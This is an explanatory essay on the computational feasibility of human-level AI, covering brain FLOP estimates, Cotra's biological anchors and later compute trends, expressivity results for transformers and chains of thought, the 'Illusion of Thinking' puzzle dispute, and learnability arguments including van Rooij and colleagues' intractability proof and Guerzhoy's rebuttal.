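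Brains don't work by doing FLOPs, so this limit isn't a firm ceiling on the computation needed to match one. In theory, a physical system can carry out complicated computations while erasing very few bits. If the brain did this, a digital computer might need more FLOPs to match it than the brain has erasures. Most of the experts Carlsmith consulted on this point were confident that the brain is nowhere near that efficient. If its work amounts to 10^15 FLOP/s, it uses about seven million times Landauer's minimum energy on each FLOP. Carlsmith agreed that the true requirement is unlikely to exceed the limit, but he didn't consider the argument airtight.

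The fourth method compares how fast brains and computers move information. Carlsmith reports two estimates, neither of which he had checked. Paul Christiano, then an adviser to the foundation that published the report, loosely estimated that the brain's internal communication is no better than a V100's, an older Nvidia chip with about 10^14 FLOP/s. The research group AI Impacts treated each spike crossing a synapse as a step through a network, and estimated that the brain takes 2 × 10^13 to 6 × 10^14 steps per second. Supercomputers typically have 500 to 600 FLOP/s for each step per second they achieve in a standard test, which puts the brain at 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

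| Method | FLOP/s for a whole brain |
|---|---|
| Counting signals | 10^13 to 10^17 |
| Retina, Moravec's calculation | 10^12 to 10^15 |
| Retina, trained networks | 10^16 to 10^20 |
| Visual cortex | 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 |
| Energy | At most 10^19 to 7 × 10^21 |
| Communication | Up to 10^14, or 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 |

In Carlsmith's personal judgment, 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the brain, given the right software, and there is less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is needed. He warns in the full report that neuroscientists have no consensus on this, and that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards low figures.

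Matching a brain takes memory as well as speed. At one byte per synapse, 10^14 synapses take up 100 terabytes. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so storing them would take about 1,250 chips, even if a single chip could do all the arithmetic. When the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich simulated a brain, storing the synapses would have taken 10,000 terabytes. He didn't have that much memory, so his program regenerated the wiring at every time step.

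### From running a brain to training one

Most of the difficulty is in getting the right software. Neural networks get theirs from training, which takes far more computation than running the trained network. ResNet-152, another network for recognising images, uses about 10^10 FLOP to classify a picture, but took about 10^19 to train, a billion times as many.

Carlsmith's colleague Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated how much computation it would take to train "transformative AI", meaning AI that affects the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She made a separate estimate from each of several biological quantities, which she called anchors, assuming the algorithms of 2020.

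The lifetime anchor is the computation that a brain does while a person grows up. A billion seconds is about 32 years, so

10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 FLOP

Cotra doubted that engineers could match the efficiency of human learning, for three reasons. The language model GPT-3 had trained on about a hundred lifetimes' worth of reading, babies may be born with useful expectations about faces and objects, and human inventions usually take far more resources to make than their natural counterparts. She therefore multiplied the figure by 1,000, to 10^27. Then she ruled out the amounts of computation that companies could most easily have afforded, because if they were enough, somebody would probably have built transformative AI already. That raised her median to 10^28.

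For the genome anchor, she treated evolution as a search for a good genome instead of a good set of synapses. The human genome's 750 megabytes are 7.5 × 10^8 bytes, and she supposed that engineers might need to find only that many parameters. But evolution judged a genome by how its owner's life turned out, so each test would take years of simulated experience, about five on average. She also assumed that the machine would be ten times less efficient than a brain, and so need 10^16 FLOP/s. With one test per parameter, the total is

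10^16 FLOP/s × 1.7 × 10^8 seconds × 7.5 × 10^8 ≈ 1.3 × 10^33 FLOP

Her full calculation, with a range for each quantity and a scaling law for the number of tests, has a median of about 3 × 10^33. She was sceptical of this anchor as well. Existing networks do between 1 and 100 operations per parameter at each step, while the network this anchor assumes would do millions, and nobody knew how to design it. The same reasoning implied that a model could be trained for about $2 million to learn complex new games quickly, which nobody had managed by 2020.

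The evolution anchor is the computation done by all nervous systems since the first animals with neurons, some 600 million years ago, or about 10^16 seconds. Cotra assumed that a typical ancestor was like a nematode worm with a nervous system worth 10^4 FLOP/s, and that about 10^21 such creatures were alive at any time:

10^21 animals × 10^4 FLOP/s × 10^16 seconds = 10^41 FLOP

Like Shulman and Bostrom, she thought that engineers could search more efficiently than evolution did, for instance with smaller populations. But the figure leaves out the computation needed to simulate a world for the animals to live in. It also leaves out any repeat attempts at rerunning evolution, and the selection effect in arguments from evolution means that one attempt might not be enough.

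Cotra gave the most weight to a further group of estimates that start from the brain's speed. They describe an ordinary neural network that runs on 10^16 FLOP/s and has about 3 × 10^14 weights, close to the number of synapses in a brain. The main unknown is the "horizon length", which is how much experience the network needs before anyone can tell whether a change to its weights was an improvement. For predicting the next word it is about a second, but for learning to run a company it might be years. The research group Epoch AI listed her weights in a 2022 summary:

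| Anchor | Median training computation (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, horizon up to 17 minutes | 10^31 | 15% |
| Neural network, 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, longer | 10^38 | 20% |
| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% |

Cotra assigned the remaining 10% to the possibility that all of these anchors are too low. She combined the anchors with forecasts of chip prices, spending and improvements in algorithms, and got a median date of about 2050.

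### Whether the anchors carry information

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rejected the whole approach in 2021. He pointed out that a brain uses 20 watts, yet nobody would predict that general intelligence will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because brains and computers obviously use energy differently. He thought they use computation just as differently, and that people overlook this only because they don't know how a brain uses it or how a future AI would.

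He argued that the computation needed for AGI depends on how much its designers know. Evolution worked without any knowledge, so the computation it used is very weak evidence of how much people who know something would need. To show how large the difference could be, he pointed out that a neuron fires at most about 200 times a second. Whatever a person recognises in half a second therefore takes at most 100 steps in sequence, and the brain has to make up for this with billions of neurons working at once. A chip can do billions of steps in sequence, and some problems take far fewer operations that way. Because knowledge also accumulates, he expected an estimate that starts from biology to be too high, rather than equally likely to be too high or too low.

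The failure of an earlier forecast also supported his view. In 1988 Moravec estimated that the brain performs 10^13 operations a second, and he expected human-level AI when supercomputers reached that speed, around 2010. Supercomputers reached that speed without producing human-level AI.

Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the foundation where Cotra worked, replied that her figures are best read as a rough upper limit, because if an expensive method would work, people will probably have used it or a cheaper one by the time they can afford it. On that reading, her argument doesn't require AI to use computation as a brain does. Cotra had made the same point about new methods. Karnofsky also defended measuring computation rather than watts. AI systems had been getting steadily better as their developers used more computation, and they had begun to see and to recognise speech as their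 computing power came within a few orders of magnitude of the brain's. If the same had been true of watts, he would have taken an estimate in watts seriously.

The upper limit holds only if the computation-heavy method works at all, which Yudkowsky doubted. He suspected that a network like GPT-3, scaled up to Cotra's size and trained in the same way, would stop improving not very far beyond GPT-3's level. Language models with recognisably similar designs have since gone far past that level. This counts against his guess, but it isn't a clean test, because developers have also added reinforcement learning and long chains of thought. Karnofsky's reading is the better defence of the anchors, but it supports only the claim that a certain amount of computation would be enough, not that the middle of Cotra's range is the most likely amount needed.

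### What happened after 2020

Training computation for a language model is roughly

6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

because each token takes about two FLOP per weight in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. Google's PaLM, from 2022, had 540 billion weights and trained on 780 billion tokens, which comes to 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. That was already more than the 10^24 of a human lifetime. The largest estimate that Epoch AI has published is about 5 × 10^26 for xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, or 500 lifetimes.

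Even this understates the progress, since Cotra's anchors assume the algorithms of 2020. In the 2026 essay *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, the blogger Scott Alexander compares her forecast with later data on "effective" computation, which counts gains in efficiency as well as FLOPs. The forecast implied that effective computation would grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold a year. Over five years, that rate gives a total increase of about 140,000-fold, compared with about 600-fold at the forecast rate.

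Cotra was fairly close on spending and chip prices. Her main mistake was to underestimate how fast algorithms would improve. She relied on a study of image recognition in which the computation needed for a fixed result halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress towards transformative AI, with a halving every two to three years, and warned that she had spent less time on this than on any other part of the model. In practice, algorithmic efficiency at the frontier roughly tripled every year. When John Crox put the newer growth rates into Tom Davidson's later version of the model, it predicted AGI in 2030.

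Agreement with current expectations does not test the anchors, although Alexander is impressed by how close the forecast comes to them once one or two numbers are corrected. The corrections also concern how fast computation grows, not how much is needed. The lifetime anchor is the only one that events have tested so far. Efficiency tripling every year for five years is a 243-fold gain, so Grok 4's training was equivalent to about 10^29 FLOP at 2020 efficiency. That is ten times Cotra's median for this anchor, and AI has not yet had an effect like the Industrial Revolution, so she was right to give the anchor little weight. At the same growth rate, training runs would reach the next anchor, 10^31 FLOP, around 2027.

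Both sides of the dispute have been partly right. No new kind of AI has replaced neural networks, and progress has been smooth enough to measure in effective FLOPs, as Cotra assumed. But better algorithms made her predicted date much too late, and Yudkowsky had said it would be too late.

Whether current hardware is fast enough depends on which estimate is right. If Grok 4's training took 100 days, the computers averaged about 6 × 10^19 FLOP/s, enough to run 60,000 brains at Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s each. If that estimate is right, processing speed has not been the obstacle for some time, and researchers still need a way to find the right software. If a brain instead requires 10^21 FLOP/s, the same computers could not run even one.

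Current language models are some evidence for the lower figures. Even if DeepSeek's V4-Pro used all of its 1.6 trillion weights for every token, reading at a human speed of about five tokens a second would take 1.6 × 10^13 FLOP/s, less than 2% of Carlsmith's 10^15. The model can't do everything a brain does, so this doesn't settle how much a complete replacement would need. But if the brain needed 10^21 FLOP/s, writing software and discussing chemistry would take up only one part in sixty million of its useful computation, which is hard to believe.

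The claim that training has used more computation than a human brain does in a lifetime also depends on how many FLOP/s it takes to match a brain. Grok 4's training equals about 16,000 years of one brain's activity at 10^15 FLOP/s, but less than six days at 10^21 FLOP/s.

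## What a neural network can compute

Fast hardware doesn't help if no setting of a network's weights would produce the desired behaviour. Theorems about what networks can compute concern only whether such weights exist, not whether training would find them or whether the behaviour would stay correct on examples outside the training data.

### Approximating any continuous function

In 1989 George Cybenko, and separately Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White, proved versions of the universal approximation theorem. It applies to networks with a single hidden layer, which compute

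g(x) = v₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + … + v_Nσ(w_N·x + b_N)

Here x is the list of inputs, N is the number of hidden units, the w's and v's are weights, each b is a constant added to a unit's total, and σ is the units' nonlinear function. Take any continuous function f on a closed, bounded region, and any error ε above zero. The theorem guarantees that some N and some weights give

|f(x) − g(x)| < ε for every x in the region

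The original proofs used S-shaped functions for σ, and later ones cover units that turn negative totals into zero. Writing relu for that operation, two such units can roughly compute x² between 0 and 1:

g(x) = 0.5 × relu(x) + 1 × relu(x − 0.5)

This approximation is exact at 0, 0.5 and 1, and its largest error in between is 0.0625. Each extra unit adds another bend to the line. With ten units the largest error falls to 0.0025, and with a hundred to 0.000025.

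The guarantee applies only inside the region. At x = 10 the two-unit network gives 14.5 instead of 100, and the ten-unit network gives 18.1. The theorem also puts no limit on N. A crude way to build the network is to store the answer at every point of a grid, but with ten points per input, a picture of a thousand pixels would need 10^1000 grid points. Many functions need far fewer units, but the theorem doesn't show which ones. It doesn't cover learning either, and because Cybenko's proof is by contradiction, it doesn't even show what the weights are.

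The universal approximation theorem rules out the objection that there are continuous functions that no neural network can approximate, but it is little evidence that networks can become intelligent. Polynomials have a similar property, and people don't expect them to become intelligent. Karl Weierstrass proved in 1885 that polynomials can approximate any continuous function of one variable on a closed, bounded interval.

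### Networks with memory

A person's reply depends on the whole conversation, not just the last sentence. A recurrent network can also respond to earlier input, because its units' activity at one moment affects their activity at the next. In the 1990s Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag proved that recurrent networks can simulate any Turing machine, and that 886 units are enough to simulate a universal Turing machine, which can run any program.

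A few units can hold unlimited memory only if each unit's activity can be a number with unlimited digits. In a decimal version, 0.352 stands for a pile of symbols with 3 on top, then 5, then 2. To put a 7 on top, the network divides by ten and adds 0.7, which gives 0.7352. To take it off, the network multiplies by ten and subtracts 7. A pile of a million symbols needs a number with a million digits.

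AI chips commonly use 16 bits or fewer for each number, which allows at most 65,536 values. A recurrent network on such a chip has a huge but finite number of possible states, so it can't, for example, check whether the brackets match in arbitrarily long texts. Laptops and brains also have finite memory, so the precision requirement doesn't set neural networks apart from other real machines.

### What a transformer can do in one pass

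Transformers largely replaced recurrent networks in language models, partly because they can process all the words of a training text at once. For each position in the text, a layer computes a weighted average of information from that position and earlier ones, then passes the result through a small network. Each layer needs the output of the layer below, but all the positions within a layer can be computed at the same time. A model with 100 layers therefore goes through 100 sequential stages whether the text has ten words or ten thousand, though a longer text requires more work in each stage.

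This makes one pass of a transformer much like a circuit of fixed depth. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) explain in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* that a transformer that answers immediately after reading its input can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. These are the problems that can be solved by circuits with a fixed number of stages and a number of gates that grows only polynomially with the input's length. The gates compute AND, OR, NOT and "majority", which gives 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. The result assumes that the precision of the network's numbers grows with the logarithm of the input's length. If the numbers have a fixed number of bits instead, the transformer is weaker still, and circuits without majority gates can solve every problem it can, according to Kolaitis and Sengupta's (2026) survey, *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*.

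Circuits of this kind are good at counting. If someone flips a light switch many times, whether it ends up back in its starting position depends only on whether the number of flips is odd or even. The order of the flips doesn't matter, so a circuit can count them all at once.

Swapping cups is different because the order of the swaps matters. Suppose five cups stand in the order ABCDE. Swapping the cups in the first two positions and then those in the second and third gives BACDE and then BCADE. Doing the same two swaps in the opposite order gives ACBDE and then CABDE. Counting how often each swap occurred therefore isn't enough to find the final order.

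The obvious method takes one step per swap. A quicker one combines each pair of neighbouring swaps into a single rearrangement, then combines neighbouring pairs of those rearrangements, and repeats until one remains. This takes ten rounds for a thousand swaps and twenty for a million. The number of rounds grows slowly but without limit, so a network with a fixed number of layers should have too few for a long enough series of swaps.

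Nobody has proved that a fixed-depth circuit can't track the cups. David Barrington showed in the 1980s that tracking five objects is as hard as any problem in a class called NC¹. Most researchers believe that NC¹ is larger than TC⁰, the class of problems that fixed-depth circuits of this kind can solve. If they are right, no such circuit can track five cups. But Kolaitis and Sengupta point out that it is still an open question whether TC⁰ contains every problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time. With four cups or fewer, a fixed-depth circuit can use a shortcut.

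Even if the conjecture is true, it doesn't determine when a particular model will fail. If each round took five layers, a 100-layer model with suitable weights could track a million swaps in one pass.

### Writing out intermediate steps

With a chain of thought, the model can write the new order after each swap. The next pass then only has to apply one swap to the latest order, so a thousand swaps become a thousand easy steps. How much a transformer gains depends on how many steps it may write for an input of length n:

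| Steps before the answer | What suitable weights can do |
|---|---|
| None | At most the problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | At most slightly more |
| Proportional to n | Track the cups, and do anything else that takes a fixed number of states |
| Polynomial in n | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |
| Unlimited | Anything that a Turing machine can do |

The rows up to polynomial length come from Merrill and Sabharwal, whose constructions assume an idealised form of attention and a slight change to how the network rescales its activity. Kolaitis and Sengupta report the result for unlimited steps, and a 2026 proof extended that result to the form of attention that real models use.

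In these proofs the transformer simulates a Turing machine and uses its own text as the machine's tape. For each step of the machine, the transformer writes a token recording the machine's state, the symbol the machine wrote and the direction it moved. To find the symbol now under the machine, the transformer adds up the moves to get the current position, finds the last step on which the machine was there, and looks up the symbol written on that step. For example, if the machine has moved right, right and left, it is one place to the right of where it started. It was last there on its second step, so the symbol now under it is the one it wrote on that step.

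Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (*A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, 2026) proved that allowing more steps always makes more problems solvable. For example, some problems can be solved in about n^1.1 steps but not in any number proportional to n. The proof doesn't rely on an unproven conjecture, unlike the limit on tracking cups in one pass. No fixed formula for the length of a chain of thought is therefore enough for every problem. Ordinary computers have the same limitation, because whatever formula sets the time limit, some problems take longer.

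The ability to simulate any computer is of little practical use if the simulation is too slow. Suppose a model writes 100 tokens a second and each token represents one step of a machine. The model would need more than 300,000 years to simulate 10^15 steps, about the number of operations that Carlsmith thought would match one second of a brain's work. A useful model has to do much more in each pass. Real models can also take in only a limited amount of text at once, such as 256,000 tokens.

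External memory gets around the limit on how much text a model can process at once. In 2023 Dale Schuurmans showed that an existing language model with external memory could simulate a universal Turing machine without any change to its weights. A model can also compute faster by writing a program and running it on an ordinary processor, which performs billions of operations a second.

Tools can also make long calculations more reliable. In *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026) asked models to reconstruct a hidden formula one term at a time. Each term is 1 only when certain inputs are all 1, and the formula gives 1 when an odd number of its terms are 1. The model receives the terms found so far and some new examples, and has to cancel the effect of the known terms to find the next one. For example, if two known terms are 1, they cancel,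 so an output of 1 means that the new term is also 1. A longer formula doesn't require more examples, but there is more to cancel. Without tools, both small and leading models became much worse at finding the next term as the number of known terms grew, but this didn't happen when they could write and run code.

### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Apple, reported a much more famous collapse, which started an argument. It tested reasoning models, which are language models trained to write a long chain of thought before answering, on four puzzles of adjustable difficulty. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg as needed, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of n disks takes at least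 2^n − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too.

Accuracy fell as the puzzles got harder and then dropped to nearly zero. The drop came at around eight disks in the Tower of Hanoi, and mostly at three pairs in River Crossing, a puzzle that takes only 11 moves at that size. Near that point, the models began to write shorter chains of thought, although they were well under their length limit. Giving them the solution algorithm made no real difference. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed general problem-solving abilities.

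Within days, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written mostly by the AI model Claude Opus, blamed the failures on the design of the tests. River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds three, so the models had scored zero on puzzles that can't be solved. The longest Hanoi solutions exceeded the limit of 64,000 tokens. At ten tokens per move, 13 disks take about 82,000. When Lawsen asked models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, they nearly always got it right, though there were few trials.

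Lawsen was clearly right about River Crossing, and Shojaee and colleagues at Apple dropped the impossible cases from their revised paper, along with stacks of more than 12 disks. His argument about length is weaker. He acknowledges that the collapse came well before the limit, and suggests that the models cut their answers short to avoid long lists, as some of their outputs stated. But the Apple team found that with eight disks the first wrong move typically came at around move 40 of 255, and a wrong move doesn't save any space. The short program is also weak evidence of reasoning, because it appears in many textbooks.

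A constant rate of careless errors doesn't explain the results either, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet evidently made more errors per move when the stack was larger. A first mistake after about 40 moves suggests an error rate of roughly 2.5% per move. At that rate, a model would solve the five-disk puzzle less than half the time, but Claude almost always solved it.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated both puzzles, Tower of Hanoi and River Crossing, with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for only a few Hanoi moves at a time to keep each answer short, but the model still failed at about eight disks. Two copies working together did worse and often got stuck in loops. In River Crossing, the model reliably got 100 pairs across in a boat that held four, but had much more trouble with five pairs and a boat that held three, where few sequences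 of moves work. The number of moves is evidently a poor measure of how hard a puzzle is.

Later in the year, *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) reported a solution for 20 disks with all 1,048,575 moves correct. The method uses separate calls to a language model for each move, supplies the strategy, and takes a vote on the answers. If errors are independent and a single answer is wrong one time in a thousand, a million-move solution without voting has almost no chance of being entirely correct. Taking the majority of three answers for each move raises the chance to about 4%, and taking the majority of five raises it to about 99%.

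The theory already implied that a transformer with suitable weights could carry out the Hanoi algorithm step by step in a chain of thought, so the collapse can't be due to a limit on what the architecture can compute. It showed that training had not made the models of early 2025 reliable at long procedures, even when they had the instructions. The success with 20 disks doesn't remove this weakness, because people had divided the task and supplied the strategy.

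### Which claims of impossibility survive

If a computer can simulate a brain, then a neural network can compute what a brain computes, because a transformer with enough steps and memory can do whatever a computer can. What a transformer can compute in a single pass is probably still limited, since most researchers accept the conjecture behind that limit. But people can't follow a thousand swaps at a glance either, so the limit is a reason to let a model work in steps rather than to give up on neural networks.

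Some arguments for impossibility apply to far more than neural networks. In *A Non-Formulable Theorem*, Buono (2026) uses a Gödel-style argument to claim that every consistent and sufficiently expressive finite system, including legal systems, economic models and AI, has a theorem it can't produce by itself. As with Lucas and Penrose's argument, the same limit would apply to brains if they are machines. The proof also wrongly assumes that a computer can always decide whether a system can derive a given sentence by listing all the derivations. The list is endless, so a sentence that hasn't appeared yet may still appear later.

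Bui (2025) argues in *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks* that neural networks are "architecturally insufficient for genuine understanding" at any scale, because they are static function approximators that can't restructure themselves. Bui also objects that universal approximation "addresses the wrong level of abstraction". This second objection is largely right, as the comparison with polynomials suggests.

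Bui's conclusion doesn't follow. A laptop's processor has fixed wiring, yet it can run a program that rewrites itself. A transformer with fixed weights can likewise simulate a system that changes its own structure, using its text to keep track of the changes. If "genuine understanding" means something beyond behaviour, Bui's argument is close to Searle's and doesn't limit what a machine could do. If Bui means that fixed networks are bad at acquiring new concepts, that may be right about current models, but it is a claim about learning and can't be established by a theorem about what networks can compute.

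## Whether human-like intelligence is too hard to learn from data

Even if suitable weights exist, training still has to find them. In 2024 six researchers published what they described as a proof that no practical method can learn human-like behaviour from examples, whether it trains a neural network or any other kind of program. The dispute over their proof depends on older results about which rules a program can learn efficiently.

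### What "learnable" means

In 1984, the computer scientist Leslie Valiant defined a class of rules as learnable if one efficient program can learn every rule in the class from random examples. To learn a rule, the program must find, with high probability, a rule that gives the right answer in nearly all new cases from the same source, whatever that source is. "Efficient" means that its running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem and the accuracy required.

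Suppose a bank approves a loan if the applicant meets every condition on a secret list, and the conditions concern 20 yes-or-no facts. A learner can start by assuming that all 40 possible conditions are on the list, including both "has a job" and "doesn't have a job". Each time the bank approves someone, the learner crosses out every condition that person fails. The learner never crosses out a condition on the bank's list, and with enough examples, it can use the remaining conditions to predict the bank's decisions with few mistakes.

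This doesn't take many examples. The bank can require, forbid or ignore each of the 20 facts, so there are 3^20, or about 3.5 billion, possible lists. A list that is wrong about more than 5% of applicants has at most a 0.95^500 chance, or about 7 in a trillion, of matching 500 random decisions. The chance that any list this inaccurate matches all 500 is less than 3%.

The same reasoning applies to computer programs. There are about 2^K programs of K bits, and roughly 14 × K examples are enough to rule out nearly all the bad ones at the same 5% standard. Learning a 1,000-bit program would take only about 14,000 examples. But the learner must also find a program that fits the examples, and it can't try 2^1000 programs one at a time. For the bank's rule, crossing out conditions avoids that search. For many other classes of rules nobody knows a shortcut, and for some there is good reason to think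 none exists.

### Rules that hide a cipher

The RSA cipher shows why decryption can be easy to compute but hard to learn. Anyone can encode a message, but only someone with a secret number can decode it. A toy version encodes a number by cubing it and taking the remainder after division by 33, so 2 becomes 8, 4 becomes 31, 5 becomes 26 and 7 becomes 13. Suppose a learner has to look at a coded number and say whether the original was even or odd. Its training examples are

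8 → even, 31 → even, 26 → odd, 13 → odd

Someone who knows the secret number, 7, can work out the answer by raising 8 to the seventh power, which gives 2,097,152. Dividing that by 33 leaves a remainder of 2, so the original number was 2, which is even.

A learner could memorise this toy cipher, but real ones replace 33 with a number of more than 600 digits. Anyone can make unlimited training examples by encoding numbers they choose. If a learning program could use these examples to predict "even" or "odd" noticeably better than chance, anyone could use the program to break RSA. In the late 1980s Michael Kearns and Valiant used this kind of argument to show that, unless such ciphers are insecure, no efficient learning method, existing or future, can learn every rule that a small network with a few layers can compute.

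Other rules are hard only for some learners, so when one training method can't learn a rule, another may still be able to. Suppose a light is on when an odd number of the switches in a secret group are up, and the group contains 25 of 50 switches. The forum post *The subset parity learning problem* discusses this kind of rule as an obstacle to training by small steps. A guess that is wrong about one switch predicts the light correctly only half the time, no better than a guess that is wrong about twenty, so the learner gets no sign that it is getting closer. But someone who treats each example as an equation, in an arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, can usually find the group with school algebra from little more than 50 examples.

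### Why every learner needs a bias

A learner must also have some preference among the rules that fit its data. The no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert published for machine learning in 1996, shows why. If there are only three possible inputs, a, b and c, and each is labelled 0 or 1, there are eight ways to label them. A learner sees the labels of a and b and has to predict the label of c. One learner predicts that c has the same label as b, and another predicts the other label.

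| a | b | c | "Same as b" | "Opposite of b" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Right | Wrong |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | Wrong | Right |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | Wrong | Right |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | Right | Wrong |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | Right | Wrong |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | Wrong | Right |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | Wrong | Right |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | Right | Wrong |

Both learners are right in four of the eight worlds. No other learner can do better on average, because whatever the labels of a and b are, two worlds remain, and c is labelled 0 in one and 1 in the other.

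Now suppose a, b and c are three temperatures in rising order, and the label is 1 if a certain metal melts at that temperature. A metal that melts at one temperature also melts at any higher one, so the only possible worlds are 000, 001, 011 and 111. "Same as b" is right in three of these four worlds, and "opposite of b" in one. The first learner has a better inductive bias for this problem, meaning its built-in assumptions fit how the world works.

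Majumdar uses the no-free-lunch theorem against definitions of AGI as a system that can learn any task from data. He is right that no system can do that, but people can't either. Grigoryan (2026), in *Computational irreducibility and the limits of optimization*, warns students against a common misreading of the theorem. The theorem implies that no algorithm is best for every problem, but one algorithm can still be better than others for a particular problem. Whether networks can learn human abilities depends on whether their biases suit those abilities, which the theorem doesn't address.

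### The Ingenia theorem

The 2024 proof comes from *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, by van Rooij, Guest and colleagues. They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like AI by machine learning. She can draw as many examples as she likes from a distribution D. Each example is a pair (s, b), where s is a situation and b is something a person might do in it. Both are strings of 0s and 1s, and s has n bits. B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of behaviours that are human-like in situation s.

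Her task, called AI-by-Learning, is to find a program A, no longer than some limit K, such that

probability that A(s) is in B_s ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

Here |B_s|/|B| is the score that random behaviour would get, and ε(n) is the margin by which A has to beat it. The margin must be "non-negligible", which means that for large n it is at least 1/n^d for some fixed d. Her method only has to succeed with probability δ(n), which must also be non-negligible.

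This requirement is very weak. Suppose there are 1,024 possible behaviours and 32 of them are human-like, so random behaviour is human-like 3.125% of the time. If situations are 100 bits long and the margin is 1/n², a program passes if its behaviour is human-like 3.135% of the time. If δ(n) is also 1/n², only one attempt in 10,000 has to produce such a program.

Van Rooij and colleagues make the task easier in other ways too. Dr Ingenia's data contain no errors, she may use any present or future method, and a suitable program exists. They also allow human thinking to take little computation, so the only difficulty is finding the program. They argue that if the task is infeasible even under these conditions, it must be at least as hard for real engineers.

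The proof uses a more artificial problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. It supplies a source of n-bit strings, each labelled 0 or 1, and a size limit k. It also guarantees that one of two things is true:

1. Some efficient program of size at most k always gives the right label.
2. No program of size at most k, efficient or not, is right with a probability above 1/2 + 1/2^(n^(1−c)), where c is a fixed number between 0 and 1.

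The problem is to determine which case holds. If n is 10,000 and c is 0.5, the best possible score in the second case exceeds 50% by less than one part in 10^30.

A 2022 proof by Shuichi Hirahara implies that telling the two cases apart is NP-hard, even though it looks easy. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time, and an efficient method for an NP-hard problem would give an efficient method for every problem in NP.

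Van Rooij and colleagues then show that a solution to AI-by-Learning would also solve Perfect-vs-Chance. Suppose that Dr Ingenia has an efficient method:

1. Give it the labelled strings, as if the strings were situations and the labels behaviours, and set K equal to k.
2. Test the program that it produces on fresh examples.
3. Repeat this many times and keep the program with the best score.
4. If that program does noticeably better than chance, answer "case 1". Otherwise answer "case 2".

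In case 1, a perfect program exists, so the method must eventually succeed. If each run has a 1% chance of success, the chance that 500 runs all fail is less than 1%. In case 2, no program of the permitted size does noticeably better than chance, so the method cannot find one that does. With a million test examples per program, luck would typically shift a score by only about 0.05 percentage points, so a real advantage of one percentage point over chance would be easy to detect.

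The whole procedure makes random choices, takes polynomial time and rarely gives a wrong answer, so it would solve every problem in NP efficiently. Almost all complexity theorists believe that this is impossible, though nobody has proved it. Their assumption is slightly stronger than the more famous conjecture that P ≠ NP, which concerns methods that make no random choices. If the stronger assumption is true, Dr Ingenia's method can't exist.

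From this, van Rooij and colleagues conclude that creating human-like or human-level minds by learning from data is "intrinsically computationally intractable". They say any system engineers build in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy" that looks human in casual tests but fails careful ones. They extend the conclusion to single abilities such as language and reasoning. They also argue that building a mind piece by piece would not get round the theorem, because an efficient way to make the pieces and join them would be an efficient way to make the whole.

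### Guerzhoy's objection

Guerzhoy (2024) argues in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that the proof uses D in two senses. D is the distribution of human behaviour in the description of the task, but in the proof it can be any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently, including one that hides a cipher. A method that works on human behaviour might fail on the strings in Perfect-vs-Chance, which would make the first step of the procedure fail.

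The proof does work if Dr Ingenia's method has to succeed on every distribution, and Guerzhoy notes that the paper's appendix requires this. But then the proof uses nothing specific to people, and the theorem shows only that no efficient method can learn every rule that is easy to compute. Researchers have known this since Valiant's work in the 1980s.

Guerzhoy shows this by substitution. If "situations" are photographs and "behaviours" are the names of the objects in them, the same proof implies that a network can't learn to classify the pictures in ImageNet, which networks have done well since 2012. Guerzhoy's other example avoids the objection that networks don't classify pictures quite as people do. The proof also implies that it is intractable to learn whether a picture's average brightness is above or below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255, which almost any learner can do.

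This objection is decisive against the proof as van Rooij and colleagues use it. They assume favourable conditions for learning, but they also make the task much harder by requiring the learning method to succeed on every possible problem. A method that fails to meet that requirement could still learn human-like intelligence, which is only one of those problems.

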